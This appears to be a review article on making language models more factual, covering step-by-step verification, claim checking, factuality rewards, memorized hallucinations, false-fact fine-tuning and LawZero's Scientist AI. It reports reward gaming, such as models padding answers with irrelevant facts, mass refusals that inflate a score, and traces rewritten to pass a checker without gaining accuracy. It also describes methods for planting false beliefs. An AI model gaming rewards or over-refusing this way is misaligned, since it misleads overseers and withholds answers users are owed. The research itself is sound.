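VeriCoT checks a reasoning trace one step at a time. A language model translates the step into a logical formula, and a solver compares the formula with the statements accepted so far. If those statements entail the step, it passes. If they contradict it, VeriCoT reports a contradiction. If they do neither, the language model proposes additional premises from the question, the source document or common knowledge. The solver discards any that conflict with the accepted statements and checks whether the rest are enough to entail the step. If they aren't, VeriCoT labels the step "ungrounded". It labels a step "untranslatable" if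 the model cannot put it into logic.

Feng and colleagues work through an example in which Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to a document, benefits go to children under 21 who live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the trace | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | The question |
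| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | Someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | Common knowledge |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | The document |
| So Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None | Earlier steps |

The rule in the third step isn't in the document, but it follows from the document's rule, because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21.

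Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction if the second step had read "at most 15", but their formulas don't support this. The added premise is only that Charlie is at most 18, so he could still be 15. To rule that out, the solver would also need the premise that he is at least 17. Without it, the correct verdict is "ungrounded", which means that the step lacks support but may still be true, whereas a contradicted step must be false if the accepted statements are true.

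VeriCoT can also have a second language model review the premises. This judge checks whether the document supports the premises drawn from it and whether the premises from common knowledge are acceptable. It approved 87% to 96% of the premises from the document and 84% to 93% of those from common knowledge, depending on the test. But VeriCoT doesn't check Charlie's birth year against any outside record, so it remains an assertion by whoever asked the question.

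### VeriCoT as a checker and a teacher

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and tax law questions from SARA. The column for failed traces below is calculated from their figures. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Traces that passed | Passed without added premises | Right answers among passed traces | Right answers among failed traces |
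|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 3.3 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 2.9 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 0.6 | 87.0 | 79 |

Almost no reasoning traces pass VeriCoT's check unless it fills in the unstated premises. Feng and colleagues say that passing strongly predicts a right answer, which is true on ProofWriter. On BioASQ, however, traces that passed were right only about four percentage points more often than traces that failed. On both BioASQ and SARA, most traces with right answers failed, so a failure there is weak evidence about whether the answer is right.

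When Claude revised its reasoning after receiving a report of what had failed, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. A model can therefore make its reasoning easier to verify without getting more answers right.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the traces from Claude that had passed. They then trained it on preference pairs, each containing one trace that passed and one that failed on the same problem.

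| Training | ProofWriter: accuracy | ProofWriter: traces that passed | BioASQ: accuracy | BioASQ: traces that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 21.8 | 77.4 | 22.8 |
| Randomly chosen traces | 47.3 | 24.6 | 78.5 | 22.9 |
| Traces that passed | 51.1 | 23.2 | 79.7 | 22.9 |
| Traces that passed, then pairs | 51.8 | 27.8 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

The gains are small. Choosing traces that passed improved accuracy, probably because more of them had correct answers. The pairs mainly taught the model to write traces that pass. The method's main advantage is that it needs no answer key, which developers often lack for legal or medical questions.

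### Checking a text claim by claim

VeriCoT produces a list of premises, but something else has to check them against outside evidence. The usual method starts by splitting a text into small claims, because a single sentence can be partly true. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1910" contains four claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and two prizes. Three are true, but she won the second prize in 1911.

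VeriScore, a tool that several of the studies below use, automates this in three steps. A language model extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or refute, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a language model judges whether the results support the claim. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which would be 75% for the sentence about Curie. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used ten search results per claim.

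The evidence has to come from outside because the judge is also a language model and may have memorized the same false claim as the model it checks.

### Three rewards for the same response

Suppose a response makes ten claims, nine true and one false. A reward can score it in several ways. The simplest is to use the share of true claims, which here is 0.9.

An all-or-nothing reward gives this response 0. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward. A language model compares the whole response with retrieved documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

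At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combine precision, detail and relevance:

score = true claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + a × ln(1 + true claims) + b × preferred

Here "preferred" is 1 if a language model rates the response above the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weight b is 0.1. The researchers tried 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for a, the extra weight on detail.

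The table shows what happens if the model changes its response, assuming the judge prefers only the first two responses to the original model's answer.

| Response | Share of true claims | All or nothing | Mix, a = 0 | Mix, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine true claims and one false | 0.90 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| The nine true claims alone | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| One true claim | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
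| "I don't know" | No claims to score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine true, one false, 30 true but irrelevant | 0.98 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.32 |

Removing the error raises the score under every reward. But a model that can't identify the wrong claim can score just as well under the first two rewards by stating only its safest claim. The all-or-nothing reward also gives the full score for "I don't know", so it depends on a separate penalty, common in reinforcement learning, for drifting from the original model's behavior.

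The mix removes the incentive to be brief but rewards padding. With no extra weight on detail, adding 30 irrelevant true statements raises the score from 0.92 to 0.95, even though the response loses its relevance bonus. With a weight of 0.1 on detail, padding raises the score more than removing the error does.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that models trained to reason often hallucinated more than comparable models without that training. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered truthfully 53.0% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 45.2%. On HaluEval, where a model must choose the correct answer from two, their scores were 70.6% and 51.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found similar gaps in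 long answers, with 10 points between the same two models and 13 points between Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

To find the cause, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 had made an error and V3 had not. Most of the errors came from a false intermediate step, which an outcome reward never penalizes directly. Li and Ng also argue mathematically that rewarding only right answers makes training unstable. If a model is right once in 100 attempts, it learns nothing from 99 of them and changes suddenly and sharply after the other. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. This argument explains why training could go badly on hard questions, but not why it would produce more false statements.

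In the same comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, but the worst scores came from small models trained to imitate R1's traces. One of them chose the correct HaluEval answer only 11.6% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so something besides missing knowledge probably contributed, such as failing to answer in the required form.

### Rewarding true steps in the trace

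Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization), checks each sentence of the reasoning trace against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual point for a right answer.

FSPO then adjusts the credit for individual sentences. In an above-average attempt, it flips the sign for sentences the passages contradict, so if the attempt's advantage is +1.2, those sentences get −1.2. In a below-average attempt, it flips the sign for sentences the passages support, which makes them more likely even though the attempt did badly overall. Sentences the passages neither support nor contradict keep the attempt's credit, so an invented detail can still get positive credit if no passage mentions it and the answer is right.

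The training data combined 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems. These are the results, in percent:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA (Chinese) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 | 65.2 |
| The same, after FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 | 77.5 |
| The same, after FSPO | 41.1 | 67.1 | 42.0 | 86.2 |

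Part of these gains comes from practice at mathematics and at answering in the right format. Li and Ng also trained the Qwen model on the same data with a reward for the final answer only. FSPO did better than this version on both HaluEval and a mathematics test, so the step checks helped. Using 8,000 fact questions instead of 2,000 made performance on mathematics worse and did not improve the HaluEval score.

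In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also check the facts in the trace, but they reward the model for refusing to answer too. A right answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also gains or loses a point for format and gains up to one more for the share of facts in its trace that a knowledge base supports.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions with short answers. After training, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, but refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the number of correct answers stayed at five.

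The refusal points also seem to matter more than the fact-checking. Training without fact-checking in the reward gave 60.7% wrong answers, nearly as good as the full method. Training with fact-checking but no points for answers or refusals gave 80.7%, though this version did best on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 47.5% compared with 40.9% before training. With the full reward, the GPQA score fell to 36.9%. That loss may be noise, because when Ren and colleagues averaged five runs, the full-reward score rose slightly, from 45.5% to 47.0%.

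Amatya and colleagues calculate that this reward is higher on average for refusing than for answering whenever the model has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a 7-billion-parameter model almost never has that high a chance. In Amatya and colleagues' test on 500 SimpleQA questions, the version of the model that Ren and colleagues released refused 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the original. It got two right, down from the original's nine. Its published score still went up because that score counts only the questions the model attempts.

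The training was also sensitive to its setup. Amatya and colleagues' model refused only 0.2% of questions by the end of training when they started with supervised fine-tuning and used the published settings. It refused nearly all questions when they skipped the fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the released code.

### Rewarding true claims in the answer

Meta's method checks the final answer and leaves the trace alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first made VeriScore much faster, cutting the time to check a response from about two minutes to under five seconds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts, choosing the most accurate of ten responses to each, and then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more. These are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers:

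| Reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
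| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The main result, a 23.1-point drop in hallucinations, comes from the version that rewards precision and relevance. Almost a third of that version's claims are still unsupported. Its answers contained 23% more supported claims than the original model's, although it did not reward detail separately. The "+1" in the formula already favors longer answers, because nine true claims score 9/10 and one scores only 1/2.

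Without the relevance term, the judge rated the answers lower even as their factual scores rose. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed facts about immigration law. Weighting detail heavily brought back some of this padding, as expected from the arithmetic above.

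Training on preference pairs instead of live attempts raised the supported share almost as much, to 67.8%, but the judge preferred only 37.8% of the answers. Meta's final version did not have this problem, at least on questions that ask for facts. The study did not test whether the training affected mathematics or coding.

Chen, Asai and colleagues did test other skills. They trained two Qwen3 models with the all-or-nothing reward and compared it with VeriScore's share of supported claims, which they used without Meta's relevance term. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B:

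| Training | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All or nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training reduced the number of claims in the model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

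After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time on PopQA, a test of short factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the instructions required a guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased its knowledge of the answers.

The model mostly kept its other skills, although its score for following precise instructions fell from 87.2% to 85.2%. The researchers stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so these tests helped determine the final model and are not an independent check on it.

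Training needed a penalty for drifting from the original model. In a comparison of penalty weights, the model wrote short, uninformative answers at 0.001 but not at 0.003. The main 8-billion-parameter model was trained at 0.001 without this problem, so the right weight seems to depend on the model.

### An independent test

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five factuality methods they tried, including KnowRL and one from Meta. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and ran the same tests, no method improved substantially on the original model. On biographies, for example, 35.1% of the original model's claims were supported, compared with 34.2% after Meta's method and 28.1% after KnowRL.

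The reproduction's result is only weak evidence against Meta's method, because the reproduction used about a tenth of the published training steps and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. It is stronger evidence that such training carries over poorly to other tasks. After the short version of Meta's training, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, and nearly all of this loss came from the supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The five methods did not include the all-or-nothing reward.

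The reproduction also found more padding. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual precision and 0 for relevance. Amatya and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting the reward. However, 36% of biographies from the model trained with Meta's reward contained true but irrelevant claims, and the rate was at least as high for every other method that produced long answers. Although the reward fails to discourage padding, these figures don't show that it caused any.

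### When the checker is wrong

Every reward in this section is computed as if the checker's verdicts were correct. To test this assumption, two researchers from Amatya et al. labeled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many rejected claims had support that the checker had missed. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these figures don't give an overall error rate, but they suggest that training often penalizes true statements.

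A checker's errors can teach a model to say less. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, each independently. If the reward requires every claim to pass, a response with ten true claims would earn it about 60% of the time (0.95^10), while a response with two would earn it about 90% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by looking for contradictions in the response as a whole instead of requiring support for each claim.

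The methods differ in how they treat a claim that no retrieved page mentions, such as that an obscure painter was born in Leeds. VeriScore counts the claim as unsupported, so a model learns to avoid true but poorly documented facts. The binary reward doesn't penalize the claim, so a model can safely invent details that nobody has written about. Under FSPO, whether the claim is reinforced depends on the rest of the attempt. None of these approaches is right in general, because missing evidence doesn't show whether the claim is true.

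Checkers often find no evidence for a claim, and how often this happens depends on the source they search. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of the untrained model's claims that were supported fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Switching the source changed the scores more than any training method did, and it also changed the ranking of the methods.

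Sources can also be wrong or out of date. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. If a page still lists a country's former prime minister as the current one, the checker would reject a correct answer about the new one. If a page repeats a popular myth, training rewards the model for repeating it too. A verified claim can still be wrong, so a model should name its source and, where possible, the date.

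Public sources can't settle some claims, including predictions, matters of taste and private facts such as the date on an unpublished contract. The checker needs a verdict other than "true" or "false" for these claims.

### Learning to search while reasoning

The rewards described so far use a search engine to grade a model that cannot search. Other work trains the model to run its own searches. *EAVer*, a September 2026 system for checking long responses, builds on earlier methods such as Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. According to the paper, those methods reward only the final outcome and let the model work out when to search and what to search for.

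Several systems from 2026 apply the idea to fact-checking. In *OpenFC* (2026), the model alternates between reasoning and either searching the web or opening a page, until it stops on its own or reaches a limit on tool calls. Its possible verdicts include conflicting evidence, when credible sources disagree and nothing resolves the conflict, and not enough evidence, which doesn't imply that the claim is false.

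OpenFC also gives each claim a cutoff, the day it was published, and the model cannot see pages that are newer or have no clear date. If someone wrote in 2024 that a company had 500 employees, a page from 2026 that gives 900 won't be used to judge the claim false. The cutoff also keeps the model from simply finding a later fact-check of the same claim. But it hides later corrections, which a user who wants to know what is true today would need.

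The system in *From Verdict to Process* (2026) checks a claim in three stages. The model writes questions that would help settle the claim, searches for an answer to each, and then gives its verdict. It keeps each answer but clears the search results before the next question, so old pages don't crowd out new ones. The reward covers the process as well as the verdict, for much the same reason that developers reward steps in a proof.

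The retrieval agent in *ToE* (2026) learns which source to search next, with at most five searches per claim. It counts the passages for and against the claim and gets a reward after every search. It also receives labels for whether the claim is an opinion or a prediction. Counting passages is risky if many of them copy the same original, because the copies add no independent evidence.

Checking a long response takes many searches if each claim needs its own. EAVer therefore trains one model to group related claims, search for evidence, reuse what it has already found and judge each claim.

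All four systems check a claim or response that someone gives them. A model answering the question about Charlie's benefits would also have to identify which of its own premises need checking. VeriCoT's list could help, because it separates the document's rule, which the model could check against current law with a search, from the statement about Charlie's birth. A web search is unlikely to find his birth year, so unless someone produces a record, the model should answer that he qualifies if he was born in 2005, as the question states.

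## How claims and guesses in training text become stored facts

A model can track whether a claim is a fact or a guess while answering a question, yet lose that distinction in training. Training on a text makes its words more likely, including the words of a guess, a quotation or a remark that the writer takes back a sentence later. The model may later drop the "maybe" from a guess and state it as fact.

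### False statements in traces with right answers

The training text can be the model's own output. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tracked false statements from their first appearance in reasoning traces to the end of training. In their example, the right answer to a question is Mount Everest. Before giving that answer, the model writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 meters tall, then retracts both statements. An outcome reward then makes the whole trace more likely, including the two false statements, just as it would with a fallacy that happened to lead to the right answer.

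The researchers trained six open-weight models using GRPO with an outcome reward, on 3,609 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and QuALITY. TriviaQA covers common knowledge, so they started with the models as released. QuALITY's questions are about particular articles and short books, so they first trained the models on those texts and on example answers.

For each training question, the researchers randomly picked one trace that led to a correct answer. GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement from the trace, using the original story or web pages as evidence. It then turned the statement into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?", whose options were the false answer and three plausible alternatives.

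The memorization score is how much more often a model picks the false answers after training on the traces than just before. If it picked them 40% of the time before and 45% on average afterwards, the score would be 5 points. As a control, the researchers measured the same rise for false statements from questions they had kept out of training.

| Model | QuALITY: trained | QuALITY: control | TriviaQA: trained | TriviaQA: control |
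|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

The average rise was 4.83 points for statements from the training traces and 0.17 for the control. The effect is modest, but it applies to a lot of text. Depending on the model and collection, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the traces contained a false statement.

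Retracting a false statement made little difference. On TriviaQA, the average score was about 3.8 points for false statements that the model had retracted and 3.9 for those it had not. (The QuALITY models retracted too few statements for a comparison.) The model had treated "Everest is in Arizona" as a guess and rejected it within the trace, but training still strengthened the guess.

The effect was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because GRPO gives a correct attempt more credit when most of the other attempts fail, so it reinforces a false statement more strongly when the statement appears in a rare successful trace. In mathematics, this stronger reinforcement helps the model learn a strategy that worked, but a question that only requires recalling a fact has no strategy to learn.

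This pattern and the control suggest that the outcome reward is the cause. However, the control statements came from questions the models never trained on. A stricter comparison would use false statements from failed attempts at the training questions, since GRPO makes those attempts less likely.

The multiple-choice test also has limits. In one variation, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", which was the right choice. Models picked it 7.23 percentage points less often after training on the false statement, and the largest drop was from 41.6% to 24.0%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on QuALITY. But if "None of the above" is right, every other option is false, so the test seems to measure a growing preference for one false answer over the others and over rejecting them all. It doesn't show that the model prefers the false answer to the truth. They also warn that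 a model that picks a false answer from a list may not produce it unprompted. However, they found that the probability of the model writing the false statement in response to the original question rose sharply after the update and stayed above its earlier level.

They have no remedy yet. A penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.66 to 5.14, and a second round of training didn't make the models forget what they had memorized in the first. Scoring each sentence of the trace for accuracy, as some factuality rewards do, might work better, but it would also penalize traces that propose something false and then correct it, which could stop the model from trying out ideas. Another option would be to leave retracted sentences out of the training update, much as Morishita and colleagues did with the invented facts in their logic problems, but that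 would need testing.

### New facts can cause errors about old ones

Even true statements in training text can harm a model. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when fine-tuning includes facts that are new to the model. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, to control which facts were new. They taught their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about some of these people through further pre-training, then fine-tuned it to answer questions such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?"

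The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model only on questions about people it had already learned about. For each of four other versions, they replaced all the examples of one kind of fact, such as majors, with examples about unknown people. They then tested every version on known people who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions. On average, the replacement cut accuracy on the same kind of question by more than half. It also cut accuracy, by a smaller amount, on the other three kinds and on a set of real-world questions.

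The concentration of new information mattered more than the total amount. Accuracy declined slowly when the researchers replaced a small share of the majors and kept the rest. The same number of new examples caused severe errors once the researchers removed the rest, leaving only new examples about majors. A few hundred facts about an unfamiliar subject might therefore do more harm on their own than when mixed with familiar facts of the same kind.

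A model can't recall the major of someone who wasn't in its earlier training data, so training it to answer "Dentistry" for that person plausibly teaches it to name a major without using the name. It may then do the same for people who were in that data. Dang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. As the share of unknown people rose, the model's attention to the name in the question fell and its errors increased. When they added a small number of known examples near the end of training, a method they call KnownPatch, attention to names recovered and the errors became much less common.

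In further tests that varied the wording of the reasoning tasks, errors spread mainly between questions that shared words, rather than between questions with similar meanings. Labeling facts as true or false would be a hard way to prevent this spread, because the new facts were as correct as the old ones. KnownPatch addresses the spread of errors, but it doesn't stop a model from learning falsehoods.

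### What training on falsehoods does to related beliefs

Researchers sometimes train a model on falsehoods to study how its beliefs change. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of news articles, recipes or research papers that take a false claim for granted, and another model trains on them. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes using this method on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The three false claims were that cake batter needs frozen butter (part of a set of wrong baking instructions), that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on a person's location.

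The author measured belief with a probe, which estimates from a model's activations how likely it takes a statement to be true. These are the probe's average estimates for 40 simple statements unrelated to the planted claims, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games", in the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training documents | True statements | False statements | Difference |
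|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that varies by place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Ordinary mathematics problems (last row) lowered the difference by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for the three sets of false documents. An unfamiliar kind of text may therefore be enough to lower it, which casts doubt on the author's conclusion that false facts in particular make it harder to tell true statements from false ones inside the model.

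Belief in the planted claims rose in every case, but beliefs about their consequences did not always change to match. In the 8-billion-parameter model, belief in the mathematical claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94, and belief in statements the claim would make more likely rose by 0.16. Belief in the baking claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but belief in related statements barely changed. The smaller model adjusted related beliefs more consistently, but it also changed unrelated ones.

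These estimates are rough. Each set of related statements had only 20 items, and the probe was probably responding in part to how plausible a claim sounded. Before any training, it gave the claim about MakeMake II, an invented dwarf planet, a probability of 0.85 in the larger model and 0.94 in the smaller one, although neither model's data could have mentioned it.

### Recording who said what

All these experiments train a model on plain statements, whether true or not. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, propose changing the statements themselves by rewriting training text as records of who claimed what. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that even a false sentence contains something true. For example, the Sun doesn't revolve around the Earth, but Ptolemy did write that it does.

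LawZero calls the rewriting contextualization and plans to train a system called the Scientist AI on the results. Measurements, computations and proofs become factual observations, and everything else becomes a communication act, with its source and date. Applied by hand to four sentences, the rules give roughly this:

| Original text | Record | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer log: "March 1, 2026, 9:00, −4 °C" | The thermometer read −4 °C at 9:00 on March 1, 2026. | None about the reading |
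| The output of a program that tests for primes: "7919: prime" | 7,919 is a prime number. | None |
| An email: "This contract was signed in 2018." | The manager wrote in an email on May 3, 2026: "This contract was signed in 2018." | Was the contract signed in 2018? |
| A textbook: "Suppose the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | A 2024 textbook asked its readers to suppose that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | None that the record itself raises, since nobody claimed it |

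The first two records are factual observations, and the others are communication acts. Hypotheses are written as plain statements, just as factual observations are, so the hypothesis "This contract was signed in 2018" doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed the date.

Contextualization would preserve the distinction between guesses and facts, which ordinary training loses. For example, a reasoning trace could appear in training as a record that a model considered Arizona as the location of Everest and then rejected it. Learning this record would do no harm because the record is true.

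### Estimating truth instead of predicting words

Changing the records would not be enough if the model still learned only to predict the next word, because it could predict "2018" in the manager's email without evaluating whether the manager is right.

The Scientist AI's main component, the Predictor, instead receives a statement and gives the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and outputs 0.05. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability one should give a statement after weighing a broad set of possible explanations of the world by how well each accounts for all the records.

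Suppose half of a company's contracts date from before 2020. Its manager calls 90% of these old but also mistakenly calls 20% of the newer ones old. Out of 100 contracts, the manager will correctly call 45 old and mistakenly call 10 old. If the manager writes that a contract is old, the probability that it is old is therefore 45 out of 55, or about 82%. An ideal Predictor would assign a probability of about 0.82 to "This contract is from before 2020" and nearly 1 to "The manager wrote that this contract is from before 2020".

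Nobody supplies the right answer for the first of these statements, so the Predictor must learn about it indirectly. A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that could account for a record. When someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that it is true, along with other possibilities, such as the writer having a reason to lie. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training improves them according to how well they account for the records. Bengio and colleagues argue that this loses nothing, because the system could in principle still predict text if asked for the probability of each possible next word.

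Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit of contextualized data with an internet full of pages stating that the Earth is flat. Under ordinary training, each new page would make a model more likely to repeat the claim. With contextualized data, the pages would mainly teach the model about the people who write them.

For this to work, the model must also recognize which pages are copies. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability for a claim, and a page making the claim is 1.5 times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Twenty independent pages would raise the probability to about 97%. If nineteen of them copied the first, it should rise only to about 1.5%. Source and date labels can help the model work out who copied from whom, but they are not enough on their own.

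### Who decides what is verified

People who design the contextualization step would decide which sources can produce factual observations. LawZero applies the rule loosely in its own examples. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" among the verified facts, although it is a conclusion from many observations rather than a direct measurement. They also write that scientific theories should enter the data as claims, which the model can then assess as hypotheses. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio treated even the statements in scientific papers as claims.

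The signed contract would be another borderline case. A scan can establish that the document bears a 2018 date, but the date itself is strictly a claim by the signatories, so it is safest to record only what the document shows.

Recording a false claim as an observed fact does much more harm than recording a true measurement as something a laboratory reported. When a true measurement is recorded as a report, the model loses some certainty but can regain it from other evidence. When a false claim is recorded as an observation, the model must treat it as certain, so no contrary evidence can lower its probability, and the model has to distort its other beliefs to fit it. For example, a broken thermometer's reading does much more harm if it is recorded as the actual temperature than if it is recorded as what the thermometer showed.

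Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will occur. They propose treating a source as a claim unless there is a strong reason not to, looking for suspicious records, and having the system abstain more often where safety is at stake. These precautions reduce the number of false "facts", but they don't establish how many the Predictor could tolerate.

Someone might also plant falsehoods in the training text. When an audience member raised this, Bengio replied that the data would record a planted claim only as something a web page said on a certain date. He added that the developers would have to secure the process that collects and labels the pages. According to the paper, this would not stop an attack on the labeling system itself.

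Bengio and colleagues handle moral and other contested claims more simply, by recording that someone made them. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, but they can agree that a particular person said it, so recording it as a claim avoids taking sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this also means the Predictor isn't guaranteed to find the moral truth, if there is one.

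### Can a label carry the meaning of truth?

Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the records would be claims, so a model might learn the factual form from temperatures and prime numbers but be unable to apply it to history or politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to consider the truth of every claim, so the model would practice using the factual form in every subject.

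That practice doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended meaning. For example, many people have written that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If the model learned to use the factual form to mean "most people believe this", it could explain why so many people wrote the claim by giving the plain statement a high probability. It would then report a popular myth as true.

Bengio and colleagues' defense is that a statement gets its meaning from everything it has to fit. "The wall is visible from the Moon" must agree with its paraphrases and translations, contradict "the wall is too narrow to see from there", and fit measurements of the wall's width and of human eyesight. If the model gave the sentence a private meaning, such as "most people believe this", that meaning would conflict with some of these, and the model would need a more complicated explanation of the data. This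 argument is good when measurements could contradict the claim, but weaker for a claim about a private conversation in 1850, where other people's claims may be the only evidence. For weakly supported statements, Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor should be unsure or abstain.

The paper treats its assumptions about meaning as untested, not proved. In his talk, Bengio said that drift in the meaning of these hypotheses might be the hard part of the plan, and that he couldn't completely rule it out. The paper suggests asking about the same claim in both forms, rewording or translating it, and trying the factual form on subjects where the training text contained mostly claims.

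Fornasiere and colleagues still had no algorithm for contextualization as of July 2026. They describe the work as under way, with experiments on each component at increasing scale. Two experiments on ordinary language models give some idea of the effect labels can have.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports training models on false documents that opened with a clear warning, such as a sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models could tell from the warning that the documents were false. Training on them still made the models more likely to believe the claims, and the warnings weakened the resulting beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false. Another variation suggests that a model does not absorb the claims if it treats them during training as a role to play, so how a model treats a label during training may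 matter more than the label's wording.

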